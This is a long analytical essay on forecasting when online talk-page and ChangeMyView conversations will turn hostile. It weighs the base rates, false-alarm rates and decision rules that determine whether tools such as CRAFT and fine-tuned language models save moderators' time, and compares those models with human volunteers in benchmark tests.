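The 1 percent figure is rounded from rates of personal attacks among individual comments. Wulczyn and colleagues drew 37,611 comments at random from English Wikipedia's talk pages and had about ten annotators judge each one. A majority of annotators saw a personal attack in 0.9 percent of the comments. The researchers then ran their classifier on 2.2 million comments from 2015 and estimated a rate of 0.8 percent.

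A conversation is more likely than a single comment to contain an attack, because it usually has several comments. *WikiConv* (2018), a reconstruction of talk-page history, contains roughly 91 million English conversations and 212 million actions, or about 2.3 actions per conversation. Some of those actions are edits to earlier comments or deletions, so the average number of comments per conversation is lower. If every attack were in a different conversation, about 2 percent of conversations would contain one. The true share is probably lower, because attacks cluster in the same conversations. The share that derail is lower again, because derailment by definition excludes conversations that open with an attack.

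However, an average over all conversations includes many that end after a single comment and can't derail. CRAFT's test conversations are longer. Those that Zhang and colleagues assembled in 2018 averaged 4.6 comments. If 0.9 percent of comments are attacks, at most about 4 percent of conversations of that length would contain one. A base rate between 1 and 4 percent therefore seems plausible for ordinary talk-page discussions of more than a comment or two. In that range, between 2 and 7 percent of CRAFT's alerts would be correct.

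The base rate also depends on whose judgement counts. Wulczyn and colleagues estimated that only 17.9 percent of attacks led to a warning or a block within a week. If a tool were meant to predict only the offences that moderators will act on, the base rate could be several times lower. But these records don't distinguish attacks that moderators missed from attacks they chose to tolerate, so inaction is weak evidence that they would not have wanted a warning from the tool.

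On ChangeMyView, the records come from the moderators. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) reports that 22,788 of 4,176,818 comments were removed, or 0.55 percent, and that 8,463 of 73,047 discussions had at least one removal, or 11.6 percent. The second rate is much higher because a discussion includes an opening post and everything beneath it, on average 57 comments. CRAFT scores single chains of replies, each a small part of such a discussion, so the relevant rate is presumably closer to 0.55 percent than to 11.6 percent.

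Both figures are imperfect measures of hostility. They overstate it by including removals for any broken rule, such as posting nothing but a joke. But the data begin in 2013 and the removals only in 2015, so the removal rate since 2015 must be higher. Moderators also miss violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that moderators across Reddit removed about 5 percent of the comments that broke widely shared norms in 2016–17 and about 11 percent in 2020. ChangeMyView's moderators are unusually active, so they probably miss a smaller share. Even with a base rate of 11.6 percent, CRAFT's error rates on ChangeMyView would give a precision of only about 17 percent.

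None of these measurements covers the contentious pages that Schluger and colleagues chose for the prototype, and attacks are probably more concentrated in some places than others. Wulczyn and colleagues found that 15.6 percent of comments right next to an attack on the same page were also attacks, compared with 0.7 percent of those next to a harmless comment. They also found that comments by anonymous users were six times as likely to be attacks as comments by registered users. So it would not be surprising if 5 or even 10 percent of conversations on the prototype's pages derailed. But about 23 percent would have to derail for CRAFT's alerts to be correct as often as the damage model's, which are correct 34 percent of the time.

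### Whether CRAFT's error rates hold on live pages

The calculation so far assumes that CRAFT would flag 44 percent of calm conversations on live talk pages, as it did in the test. This is the calculation's weakest assumption, and there are reasons to expect either a lower or a higher rate.

The main reason for a lower rate is that Zhang and colleagues paired each derailed conversation with a calm one from the same talk page. Where they had several candidates, they took the pair closest in time, so many of the calm conversations took place on pages where people were already quarrelling. A typical talk page also has many dull exchanges about formatting or broken links, and CRAFT may well give most of these a low score.

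In the example from Schluger and colleagues, the prototype's screen shows 78 live conversations, and only two have a risk score above 0.55. *Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) attributes that threshold to the original CRAFT paper. At the test's false positive rate, about 34 of the 78 would have crossed the threshold even if none was going to derail. The comparison isn't exact, because the screen shows each conversation's latest score while the test counts its highest, and some live conversations have barely begun. The 0.55 also comes from a tool that used the ChangeMyView version of CRAFT, and the Wikipedia version's threshold may be different. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that 437 false alarms per 1,000 conversations is an overestimate.

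Fewer alerts are not necessarily more accurate, though. If scores are generally lower on live pages, CRAFT may also miss more real derailments, and its likelihood ratio could stay the same. To match the damage model's likelihood ratio of 14.5 while catching 77 percent of derailments, CRAFT would need a false positive rate of about 5 percent on live conversations. The list of 78 is consistent with that rate, but confirming it would require knowing which of those conversations later derailed.

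Live talk pages would probably also produce more false alarms than the test did. Zhang and colleagues selected the test's calm conversations by keeping only those in which an automatic classifier scored every comment below 0.4 for toxicity. Annotators then removed the few that still contained something rude. Live talk pages also include discussions that get rough and then settle down, and a model that looks for tension will tend to flag them. Kim and colleagues call the Wikipedia collection "less naturalistic" because it is unlikely to contain conversations that recover from a tense moment. CRAFT's false positive rate was 51 percent on ChangeMyView, where the calm conversations did not go through this filter.

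However, recall might be higher on live pages. The requirement that conversations be civil until the attack excludes derailments preceded by open rudeness, which are probably easier to predict.

Long discussions are also more prone to false alarms. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) points out that a single stray score is enough to flag a civil conversation. Some live discussions run far beyond the test's limit of about ten comments. As a rough illustration, suppose each comment in a calm conversation had the same independent chance of triggering an alert. If five comments produced a false alarm 44 percent of the time, twenty would produce one 90 percent of the time. The real increase would be smaller because successive scores tend to move together.

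The prototype partly avoids this problem because it sorts conversations by their latest score, so a discussion that has calmed down can drop down the list. But sorting doesn't change how few conversations derail. If 1 percent do, a list of 78 will contain, on average, less than one that will derail, and even a perfect ranking would leave most of the top ten harmless. At 4 percent, the list would contain about three that derail.

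### What a stricter threshold could achieve

The stricter threshold that Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil proposed for real use should make a larger share of the alerts correct but miss more derailments. They argued that CRAFT performs well as the threshold changes, citing the area of 0.7 under its precision–recall curve. This curve plots precision against recall as the threshold varies, and the area under it is the average precision over all levels of recall.

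That curve also comes from balanced data, where random guessing would give an area of 0.5. The odds form of the formula converts a precision target for live use into the precision CRAFT would need on the balanced test. If moderators would accept one correct alert in ten, then at a base rate of 1 percent CRAFT would need a likelihood ratio of 11, which corresponds to 92 percent precision on the balanced test. CRAFT's precision at its published threshold was 64 percent.

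The area under the curve puts a rough limit on how much recall CRAFT could keep at 92 percent precision. If precision never rises as recall increases and never falls below 50 percent, an area of 0.70 limits recall to at most about a third. (The limit would be somewhat higher if 0.7 is rounded.) In the example of 1,000 conversations, CRAFT would then raise about 33 alerts, of which 3 would be correct, and would miss the other 7 derailments. A moderator could read 33 conversations, but would still have to find most of the derailments another way.

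A higher base rate makes the target much easier to reach. If 4 percent of conversations derail, getting one correct alert in ten requires a likelihood ratio of 2.7, or a precision of 73 percent on the balanced test. That is not far above what CRAFT achieved, and reaching it would probably reduce recall much less. Choosing contentious pages, as Schluger and colleagues did, may therefore improve the usefulness of CRAFT's alerts as much as a considerably better model would. For the same reason, good results on those pages would be weak evidence of how well CRAFT would perform across Wikipedia as a whole.

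When some of the same researchers put CRAFT into live use on Reddit, they kept the original threshold. *Thread With Caution* describes ConvoWizard, a browser extension that warned ChangeMyView users when a conversation they were about to join seemed tense, meaning its risk score exceeded 0.55. According to Kim and colleagues, most ConvoWizard users reported false alarms as a common problem. Chang and colleagues made the warning a deeper red as the score rose, so that users could tell a borderline alert from a strong one.

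## When an alert is worth a moderator's time

A tool can be wrong most of the time and still save its users work, provided that a correct alert does enough good and a false one costs little. A simple rule makes this comparison explicit. Let p be the precision of the alerts, B the benefit of attending to a conversation that would derail, and c the cost of reading a flagged conversation. After a false alarm, the moderator may also step in where nobody needed help. Let q be the chance of that, and h the harm it does. On average, following up an alert pays if

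pB is greater than c + (1 − p)qh

The moderator spends c on every alert, gains B only when the alert is correct, and risks h only when it is false. B, c and h have to be in the same unit, such as minutes of a volunteer's time.

### How large the benefit has to be

If the moderator never steps in needlessly, q is zero and the rule requires B to be greater than c divided by p. CRAFT's 2019 error rates give a precision of 1.7 percent if 1 percent of conversations derail, so B must exceed about 58 times c. ORES's English damage model has a precision of 23 percent when it catches three quarters of damaging edits, so B must exceed about 4.3 times c.

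Reading time also differs. At the pace Halfaker and Geiger assume, a patroller spends six seconds on an edit. Nobody has published a comparable figure for talk pages, but three minutes seems reasonable for a discussion of up to ten comments.

| What the moderator reads | Share that are real cases | Readings per real case | Time per real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations at random, 1% derail | 1% | 100 | 5 hours |
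| CRAFT's alerts, 1% derail | 1.7% | 58 | 2.9 hours |
| CRAFT's alerts, 4% derail | 6.8% | 15 | 44 minutes |
| ORES's alerts on damaging edits | 23% | 4.3 | 26 seconds |

It might be worth almost three hours of an administrator's time to reach one conversation before it derails, if the alternative is a long dispute over whether to block a valued editor. But B is usually smaller than the harm of an attack, because stepping in doesn't always work. One administrator told Schluger and colleagues that a polite comment from a third party typically puts a discussion back on topic. Another had mostly given up posting such comments because they didn't work very well. If an intervention prevents one derailment in four, and prevention is the only benefit, preventing an attack would have to be worth nearly twelve hours of an administrator's time.

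Medical researchers use the same reasoning to decide who should get a treatment. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that lowers a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1 percent of patients. Doctors should give it only to patients whose risk is at least 10 percent. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the cut-off would be 5 percent. Likewise, doubling how often an intervention calms a discussion would help moderators about as much as doubling the precision of the alerts.

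The rule probably undervalues some alerts, because it treats every conversation that doesn't derail as a waste of time. An administrator who disagreed with one of CRAFT's high scores expected the angry editor to "rage quit" rather than post an attack. If the editor had quit, the 2019 test would have counted the alert as false, even though moderators also want to avoid losing editors. Watching a conversation can also help when it doesn't prevent an attack, because the moderator can respond sooner.

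### How over-trust enters the rule

A moderator who reads each flagged conversation and relies on that reading will seldom step in needlessly, but one who acts on the score alone will do so often. The model is the same for both, but q is much higher for the second moderator, which can make a useful tool harmful.

Suppose that a correct alert is worth 100 readings (B = 100c) and a needless intervention does as much harm as five wasted readings (h = 5c). At CRAFT's 1.7 percent precision, 100 alerts bring benefits worth about 174 readings and take 100 readings to check. A moderator who never steps in needlessly has a net gain of 74 readings. A moderator who steps in after half of the false alarms also does harm worth about 246 readings, for a net loss of 172. The second moderator presumably also steps into more of the discussions that really will derail and so gets a larger B, but B would have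 to double for this moderator to break even.

In this example, the gain disappears once q reaches about 15 percent. Even a moderator who doesn't over-trust the score will sometimes step in unnecessarily, because people misjudge conversations too. Four of the nine administrators told Schluger and colleagues that they could predict derailment only in very specific contexts, and then with low confidence. They don't have to act on every suspicion, but q is unlikely to be zero even for experienced moderators.

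Higher precision makes over-trust much less harmful. At 23 percent precision, with the same values for B, c and h, a moderator who steps in after half of the false alarms would still have a net benefit equal to about 2,000 readings. Over-trust is therefore most dangerous when events are rare and the model is weak, because nearly every alert is then false.

Researchers can measure how people respond to a score instead of guessing q. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) did this for fact-checking and found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Too little trust also makes a tool less useful by lowering B, because a moderator gets no benefit from correct alerts they ignore.

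### Reading only the alerts, everything or nothing

An alert that passes the rule is better than ignoring the conversation, but reading every conversation might be better still. Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing a model with both extremes, which in medicine means treating everybody and treating nobody. Their measure, net benefit, gives credit for true cases found and subtracts a penalty for false alarms:

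net benefit = recall × base rate − false positive rate × (1 − base rate) × w

The weight w is the number of true cases that one false alarm cancels out. A doctor willing to do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer accepts up to nine needless biopsies for each useful one, so w is 1/9. In the moderator's rule, a false alarm causes a loss of c + qh and a correct alert brings a gain of B − c, so w = (c + qh)/(B − c).

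If 10 of 1,000 conversations will derail and q is again zero, following CRAFT's alerts is the best of the three choices only when B is between 58 and about 240 times c. Below that range, the moderator should ignore the alerts. Above it, the moderator should read all 1,000 conversations, time permitting, because about one in 243 of those that CRAFT doesn't flag will also derail.

F1 has no term corresponding to w, so it can't show whether a tool's alerts are worth a moderator's time. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) judged 32 performance measures by two criteria. A good measure should give its best expected score to a model with correct probabilities, and it should either measure only statistical accuracy or properly weigh the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure to fail both.

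In one example, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant gave estimates that were too low for a new group of patients. After researchers corrected this, every measure that always rewards correct probabilities improved, but the F1 score got worse. A developer who used F1 to choose between the two versions would have kept the less accurate one.

Van Calster and colleagues write about medicine, and they accept that correctly ignored cases may hardly matter in some other fields. These cases do matter to moderators, because nobody has to read the calm conversations that the tool leaves unflagged.

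The difficulty with net benefit is that someone has to choose w. Vickers and colleagues reply that a person who can't say whether a 40 percent risk is high or low can't use the prediction anyway. When people disagree about w, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) favours averaging a model's results over the range of values realistic for the decision. For the ovarian tumours, doctors from several countries gave cut-offs between 5 and 40 percent.

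Schluger and colleagues came close to collecting such cut-offs from moderators. Their interview script has the interviewer ask administrators whether they would monitor a conversation if 20, 50 or 80 percent of such predictions came true, and then which steps they would take at each level. Asking the two separately makes sense, since monitoring takes only time while stepping in also risks h. The published findings don't break the answers down by level. Even 20 percent is far above the share of CRAFT's alerts that would be correct on ordinary talk pages, since about one conversation in eight would have to derail for CRAFT to reach it.

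### How ORES users choose a threshold

Halfaker and Geiger give two examples of requests to ORES. For bots that undo edits by themselves, the request is for the threshold with the greatest recall at a precision of at least 90 percent, and for human review, it is for the threshold with the greatest filter rate at a recall of at least 75 percent. ORES looks up the threshold in the model's test results. Wikipedia's feed of recent changes repeats its request whenever a new version of the model comes out, because a score of 0.4 may not mean the same thing in both versions.

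The moderator's rule explains why the bot needs the stricter standard. A bot reads edits with almost no effort, so c is close to zero, but it acts on every alert, so q is 1. At 90 percent precision, the bot does net good if the harm of undoing a good edit is less than nine times the benefit of undoing a damaging one. At 23 percent precision, the harm would have to be less than a third of the benefit.

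A volunteer on Spanish Wikipedia built PatruBOT, which undid every edit that scored above a set threshold on ORES's damage model. The threshold was too low, and confused editors began asking the ORES team why ORES rated their work badly. Spanish Wikipedia's editors reviewed the bot's decisions together, agreed that it made too many mistakes, and had an administrator block it. SeroBOT, which had a higher threshold, replaced it in 2018 and was still running when Halfaker and Geiger wrote two years later.

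Halfaker and Geiger report that the English damage model, at a threshold of 0.32 for human review, has a precision of 0.23, a recall of 0.75 and a filter rate of 0.89. Out of 1,000 edits, a patroller would read 110 and find about 25 of the roughly 34 damaging ones. At ten edits a minute, this takes 11 minutes, compared with 100 minutes for reading everything.

A precision of 23 percent is acceptable for alerts about article edits because checking an alert is quick and a wrong decision is easy to reverse. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of an article, so anyone can restore an edit that a patroller wrongly removed, though the newcomer who made it may not come back. On a talk page, checking an alert takes minutes, and an administrator can't easily take back an unwelcome warning.

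A fixed recall target is convenient but somewhat arbitrary. Van Calster and colleagues object to such targets because the same recall can imply very different trade-offs. At the English setting, a patroller reads a little over three good edits for each damaging one. On a wiki where 1 percent of edits do damage, a model with the same error rates would still meet the 75 percent recall target, but the patroller would read more than eleven good edits for each damaging one.

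Average precision can also hide the low precision of the alerts added by lowering the threshold. *PreCall* (Kinkeldey, Gülenman and colleagues, 2019) describes an interface with a slider that shows developers how the damage model's results change with the threshold. In its example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raises recall from 57 to 75 percent and lowers precision from 35 to 22 percent. By these figures, patrollers would have about 61 more edits to read for every 1,000 edits made, and only about 6 of the 61 would be damaging. A patroller willing to read up to five edits to find a damaging one should accept the average alert at 0.3 but not the additional alerts, which take about ten readings per damaging edit. Kinkeldey and colleagues choose 0.4 for human review, which flags 8 percent of edits, compared with 12 percent at 0.3.

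CRAFT does poorly on both of ORES's criteria. At its published threshold, its recall of 77 percent meets the target for human review. But if 1 percent of conversations derail, its filter rate is about 56 percent, compared with 89 percent for ORES's damage model. CRAFT cannot reach the 90 percent precision required for bots, because at that rate it would need a likelihood ratio of about 890, and its ratio is 1.75.

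But a bot that only posts reminders might not need such high precision. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025), which forecasts derailment on the software-development site GitHub, warns that false alarms are a serious problem where calm conversations vastly outnumber toxic ones. It still suggests that scores too low to justify alerting a moderator could trigger automatic reminders to stay civil. This reverses ORES's order, in which bots need the most certainty, but it fits the rule if a general reminder does almost no harm. If people find the reminders patronising or learn to ignore them, h rises or B falls, and the case for a low threshold weakens.

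### Ranked lists

With a ranked list like the prototype's, administrators decide how far down to read, and the rule applies to each conversation in turn. If q is zero, a moderator should keep reading until the chance of derailment falls below c divided by B or time runs out.

F1 does not measure how well a model ranks the conversations it flags. Suppose two models flag the same 40 conversations, 4 of which will derail. Their F1 scores are identical, but one model ranks those 4 at the top and the other ranks them at the bottom. A moderator who only has time for the top ten would find all 4 with the first model and none with the second.

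Precision among the top k captures this difference. It is the share of the first k conversations on the list that go on to derail, where k is the number a moderator has time to read. If 4 percent of the prototype's 78 conversations were going to derail, that would be about three. Ten conversations picked at random would include 0.4 of these on average, for a precision of 4 percent. A perfect ranking would put all three in the top ten, for a precision of 30 percent. CRAFT's ranking presumably falls in between, but we can't tell where from its F1 score. Because the numbers are so small, a reliable estimate would need lists from many days.

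The number of cases found per hour of reading also accounts for time. It would reflect the benefit of a better display, which a measure of the model alone can't. Three of the administrators wanted a summary of how each conversation ended up. If a summary cut the average reading time from three minutes to one, moderators would find three times as many cases per hour, the same gain as raising precision from 1.7 to about 5 percent. The measure would also count time spent rereading a conversation that stays near the top of the list for days.

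Neither precision among the top k nor cases per hour seems to have a published value for derailment forecasting. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil report accuracy, precision, recall, false positive rate, F1 and a precision–recall curve. *Toxicity Ahead* uses precision, recall and F1, and *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* adds accuracy. Schluger and colleagues leave a quantitative study of their list to later work. Researchers could measure precision among the top k without moderators by running CRAFT on old talk pages as they stood on a given day, saving the ten highest-ranked conversations, and checking what happened next. Measuring cases per hour would require timing people as they read.

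Van Calster and colleagues recommend another measure of ranking, the area under the ROC curve. For derailment, this is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen conversation that derails higher than a randomly chosen calm one. It doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can be estimated on a balanced test set. But they stress that no value is high enough to call a model useful. The measure also covers the whole list, whereas a moderator reads only the top.

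A list also lets a moderator wait to see whether the next comment raises a tense conversation's score, whereas an alert requires a decision straight away. Kim and colleagues' method for holding back alerts serves a similar purpose.

A list only helps a moderator who is looking at it. Schluger and colleagues suggest that a later version could notify moderators when the score of a conversation they are following passes a level they have set. These alerts should be much more precise, because the moderator has already picked out conversations that seem likely to go wrong. If one in five of those conversations derailed and CRAFT's error rates stayed the same, about 30 percent of its alerts would be correct.

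### When misses cost something

The rule for a single alert does not account for derailments the model misses. If moderators keep looking for trouble exactly as they did before, these misses do no extra harm, because moderators would have found or overlooked the same conversations without the tool. The list can then only add to what they find.

Volunteers who read CRAFT's alerts may well spend less time on their own searching, and whether they lose by this depends on how good that searching was. The alerts are better than reading at random, but administrators already have ways of choosing what to read. They respond to requests for help, and several told Schluger and colleagues that they judge risk from the topic or from who is taking part. If more than 1.7 percent of the conversations they now choose to read go on to derail, replacing those conversations with CRAFT's alerts would make them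 less effective. A request for help probably points to real trouble far more often than that. Moderators would do better to use the alerts on pages they already consider risky, to add to their own judgement.

Over-trust can also make misses more harmful, because a moderator who is worried about a discussion may see a low score and stop watching it. Suppose moderators now catch 30 of every 100 derailments by themselves. If CRAFT misses 23 percent of those, as it did in the 2019 test, and moderators always believe a low score, they will miss about 7 of the 30. To find 7 others through alerts, at 58 readings each, they would have to read about 400 flagged conversations.

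## Benchmark tests of derailment forecasting from 2018 to 2026

Whether an alert is worth a moderator's time depends on the forecaster's error rates, and most of the calculations so far rely on a single 2019 test of CRAFT. Researchers have since rerun that test, tried newer models on larger collections, and asked people to do the same task. All of these tests are offline, meaning that the forecaster works through finished conversations and nobody intervenes.

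### People and models in 2018

Zhang and colleagues ran the first comparison between people and models. Volunteers and simple statistical models were given pairs of conversations and had to pick the one in each pair that would end in an attack. The volunteers were right 72 percent of the time. A model that counted words was right 56.7 percent of the time, and a model that used markers of politeness and the kind of remark that opened the conversation was right 61.6 percent of the time. Adding scores from an automatic toxicity classifier to the second model raised its accuracy to 64.9 percent.

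The politeness model relied on cues that most readers would recognise. Direct questions and sentences beginning with "you" were more common at the start of conversations that later derailed, while thanks, greetings and hedges such as "it seems" were more common in those that stayed civil. Knowing how experienced the editors were, or whether they were anonymous, hardly helped prediction.

The gap between 72 and 64.9 percent is uncertain. The volunteers judged only 100 pairs, which leaves a margin of error of about nine points either way, and three people voting together usually do better than one. But this was probably the best evidence available in 2022, when Schluger and colleagues wrote that models were still less accurate than people.

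### CRAFT's score in later runs

CRAFT's published F1 of 69.8 percent on Wikipedia was higher than the averages later studies found. Neural network training starts from random values, so results vary somewhat between runs. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, trained CRAFT ten times and got an average F1 of 66.9 percent and accuracy of 64.4 percent. Their best run was close to the published result. Tran and colleagues later averaged five runs and got an F1 of 66.5 percent and an accuracy of 64.8 percent.

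Both averages are close to the 66.7 percent that a system would get by flagging everything, so on the measure used in the 2022 argument, a typical run of CRAFT is no better than a system that ignores the conversation. However, CRAFT's likelihood ratio barely changed, from 1.75 in 2019 to about 1.73 in the five runs by Tran and colleagues, so the earlier calculations about false alarms still hold.

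### Thirteen models on the same conversations

Before 2025, papers on derailment used incompatible tests. Only some gave the model information about when a conversation was about to end, and only some tuned the alert threshold. Tran and colleagues therefore tested 13 models under identical conditions. They extended the ChangeMyView collection to 19,578 conversations, half of which derailed, kept a fifth for the final test, and averaged the results over five runs.

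All the models except CRAFT were general language models that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on the labelled conversations. BERT and DeBERTaV3 are older designs that encode text, while Llama, Gemma2 and Phi4 can also write it. The table lists six of the 13 models, with likelihood ratios calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Accuracy, ChangeMyView | Recall | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Likelihood ratio, Wikipedia |
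|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 1.5 | 64.8% | 1.7 |
| BERT-base | 65.3% | 70.1% | 39.5% | 1.8 | 66.5% | 2.0 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 68.9% | 73.7% | 36.0% | 2.0 | 67.8% | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 73.2% | 33.2% | 2.2 | 68.5% | 2.0 |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 2.2 | 69.2% | 2.0 |
| Phi4 14B | 70.5% | 78.4% | 37.5% | 2.1 | 68.8% | 2.3 |

Gemma2, the most accurate model on both collections, raises far fewer false alarms than CRAFT on ChangeMyView, and its recall is only five points lower. F1 rises only from 68.5 to 72.3 percent, which understates the improvement. The improvement is smaller on Wikipedia, where Schluger and colleagues ran their prototype. Gemma2's false positive rate on that collection is 36.9 percent, and CRAFT's is 40.5 percent.

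The ChangeMyView conversations also contain more open hostility than the Wikipedia ones. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard ran an automatic toxicity detector on the earlier version of the ChangeMyView collection and found toxic language before the last comment in 31.9 percent of conversations, compared with 0.1 percent for Wikipedia. Models that appear to forecast derailment on ChangeMyView may therefore sometimes be detecting hostility that has already begun.

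In another experiment that supports this, Tran and colleagues gave Gemma2 just the latest comment at each step, and its accuracy fell only from 71.0 to 68.7 percent. Much of its performance must come from recognising tense comments. This would help a moderator who can't read every page, but one who is already following the discussion would learn little from it.

The choice of threshold affected accuracy. Gemma2 was 71.0 percent accurate with a threshold tuned on separate data and 67.4 percent accurate without tuning. For the six best models, 28 of the 30 tuned thresholds were above 0.5. Tran and colleagues suspect that this is because the models overestimate the risk in tense moments that later pass. In training, a model gets each conversation only as it stood just before the last comment, so it has little chance to learn from such moments.

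### Credit for withdrawing a false alarm

The standard scoring gives a model no credit for changing its forecast after, say, an apology. Tran and colleagues added a measure, forecast recovery, that does:

recovery = (correct withdrawals − incorrect withdrawals) / number of test conversations

A withdrawal happens when the risk score rises above the threshold but is back below it by the final forecast. The withdrawal is correct if the conversation stays civil and incorrect if it derails.

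CRAFT has the best recovery score of the 13 models on ChangeMyView, at +4.9 points compared with +1.8 for Gemma2, largely because it has more false alarms to withdraw. Gemma2 withdraws a slightly larger share of its false alarms, about 49 percent compared with about 43 percent for CRAFT. Mistral 7B is nearly as accurate as Gemma2 and scores +2.9, and Tran and colleagues suggest that it may suit interactive tools better.

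Adding a model's recovery score to its headline accuracy gives the accuracy of its final forecast, which is 67.7 percent for CRAFT and 72.8 percent for Gemma2. These figures are more relevant than the headline ones to the 2022 prototype, which ranked conversations by their latest score. On this measure, CRAFT is about five points behind Gemma2 instead of eight. On Wikipedia, every model's recovery score is within two points of zero, so withdrawals change little there.

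### Nine volunteers and 84 conversations

Kim and colleagues were the first to have people do the task in the same way as the models. Nine volunteers, all university students, played it as a game with ChangeMyView conversations. Players scored by raising an alert before the attack appeared, or by revealing every comment of a civil conversation without raising an alert.

After a practice round of four conversations, each player went through two rounds of ten conversations, half of which derailed. Both rounds used the same 84 conversations, a few of them more than once, but no player got the same one twice. Players found out after each conversation whether they had been right and could compare scores after each round.

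In the first round, the players were right 62.2 percent of the time. They caught 48.9 percent of the derailments and raised false alarms on 24.4 percent of the civil conversations. Their likelihood ratio was 2.0, slightly worse than Gemma2's. In the second round, they caught 55.6 percent of the derailments, and their false positive rate fell to 15.6 percent. Their accuracy rose to about 70 percent, roughly the same as Gemma2's on these conversations, but Gemma2's false positive rate was 36.2 percent.

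The second-round likelihood ratio of 3.6 is based on very few cases. With 90 judgements in each round, a false-alarm rate of 15.6 percent means 7 false alarms in 45 civil conversations, down from 11 in the first round. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio is 1.7 to 7.4, which includes Gemma2's ratio of 2.2. The players may well have learned to avoid false alarms, but some of the improvement could be luck.

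Kim and colleagues also looked at how people avoided false alarms. People seemed to sense which tense moments would pass, although the measure of tension here is the model's own score. Gemma2's risk score fell with the following comment after 61 percent of the model's alerts, but after only 24 percent of the alerts that people raised. People did not appear to be waiting for stronger signs of trouble, since the risk score averaged only 0.61 when they raised alerts, compared with 0.72 when the model raised its own.

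### Waiting when a calm reply is likely

Kim and colleagues built a method that imitates this patience. When Gemma2's risk score crosses the threshold, a second language model, trained on ChangeMyView conversations, writes ten possible replies. Gemma2 then rescores the conversation with each reply added. If more than seven of the ten scores are at or below the threshold, the system holds back the alert and waits for the real next comment.

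In one thread, people argued about whether it was fair to call an actor's relationships creepy. One participant asked another, rather sharply, what their opinion was, and the risk score crossed the threshold. Nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, so the system waited. The person who asked later explained that the question was sincere, and the conversation stayed civil. In another thread, the system waited after a rebuke for the same reason, and the score fell. It never crossed the threshold again, but the conversation ended with a comment that a moderator removed for hostility.

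On the full ChangeMyView test set, waiting reduced the false positive rate from 34.3 to 26.7 percent and recall from 76.1 to 68.4 percent. Accuracy stayed at 70.9 percent, while F1 fell from 72.3 to 70.2 percent.

A stricter threshold achieves most of the same effect as waiting. Kim and colleagues chose a threshold to give Gemma2, without simulated replies, the same false positive rate as it had with them. Recall was then 66.8 percent, 1.6 percentage points lower than with waiting. The comparison somewhat favors the threshold, because the researchers chose it using the test data.

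They also tried stricter versions of the waiting rule. The strictest holds back an alert if more than one of the ten replies is calm. The table compares these versions with people and adds the share of alerts that would be correct if 1 percent of conversations derailed.

| Forecaster on ChangeMyView | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Correct alerts at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
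| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Gemma2 | 70.9% | 76.1% | 34.3% | 2.2 | 2.2% |
| Gemma2, stricter threshold | 70.0% | 66.8% | 26.7% | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| Gemma2, waiting | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% | 2.6 | 2.5% |
| Gemma2, strictest waiting rule | 67.2% | 51.3% | 16.8% | 3.1 | 3.0% |
| People, first round | 62.2% | 48.9% | 24.4% | 2.0 | 2.0% |
| People, second round | 70.0% | 55.6% | 15.6% | 3.6 | 3.5% |

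At a 1 percent base rate, a moderator would read about 69 of CRAFT's alerts for each derailment found, 46 of Gemma2's, 40 with waiting, and 29 if practised volunteers raised the alerts. Progress since CRAFT cuts the reading by about 40 percent. But even with the best row in the table, a moderator would read dozens of harmless conversations to find one that will derail, and its recall is little more than half.

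The method didn't help on Wikipedia. The false positive rate fell only from 36.7 to 35.3 percent, while recall fell from 75.4 to 71.6 percent, which leaves the likelihood ratio at about 2.0. A stricter threshold would have done better. The lack of improvement is unsurprising because few conversations in the Wikipedia test set recover from a tense moment. Waiting could be more useful on live talk pages.

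### Are models still less accurate than people?

On ChangeMyView, the gap in accuracy between people and models that the 2022 argument assumed has closed. Gemma2 is about as accurate as volunteers with some practice, and more accurate than the same volunteers were in their first round. The volunteers raised fewer false alarms, which matters more when derailments are rare, but the model's false-alarm rate comes close to theirs under the strictest waiting rule. With only 45 civil conversations per round, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

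The volunteers were students who had seen at most 14 of these conversations before the second round, so they are a weak baseline. An administrator who has watched a page for years knows the topic and often the people, but nobody seems to have compared experienced moderators with a model.

Even a forecaster no better than a student could direct a moderator to discussions they would never have opened.

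### Tests with a single forecast

Some published accuracies come from an easier task than live forecasting. In *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) gave their models the whole conversation except the last comment and had them predict whether that comment would be an attack. A live tool has to make a prediction after every comment, without knowing when the conversation will end.

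Their best system also writes five possible continuations of a conversation, classifies the conversation with each one added, and takes the majority verdict. On the Wikipedia test set, this raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Mistral model from 64.5 to 71.4 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given four examples and no fine-tuning, reached 65.1 percent. Its recall and precision imply that it flagged about 58 percent of the civil conversations.

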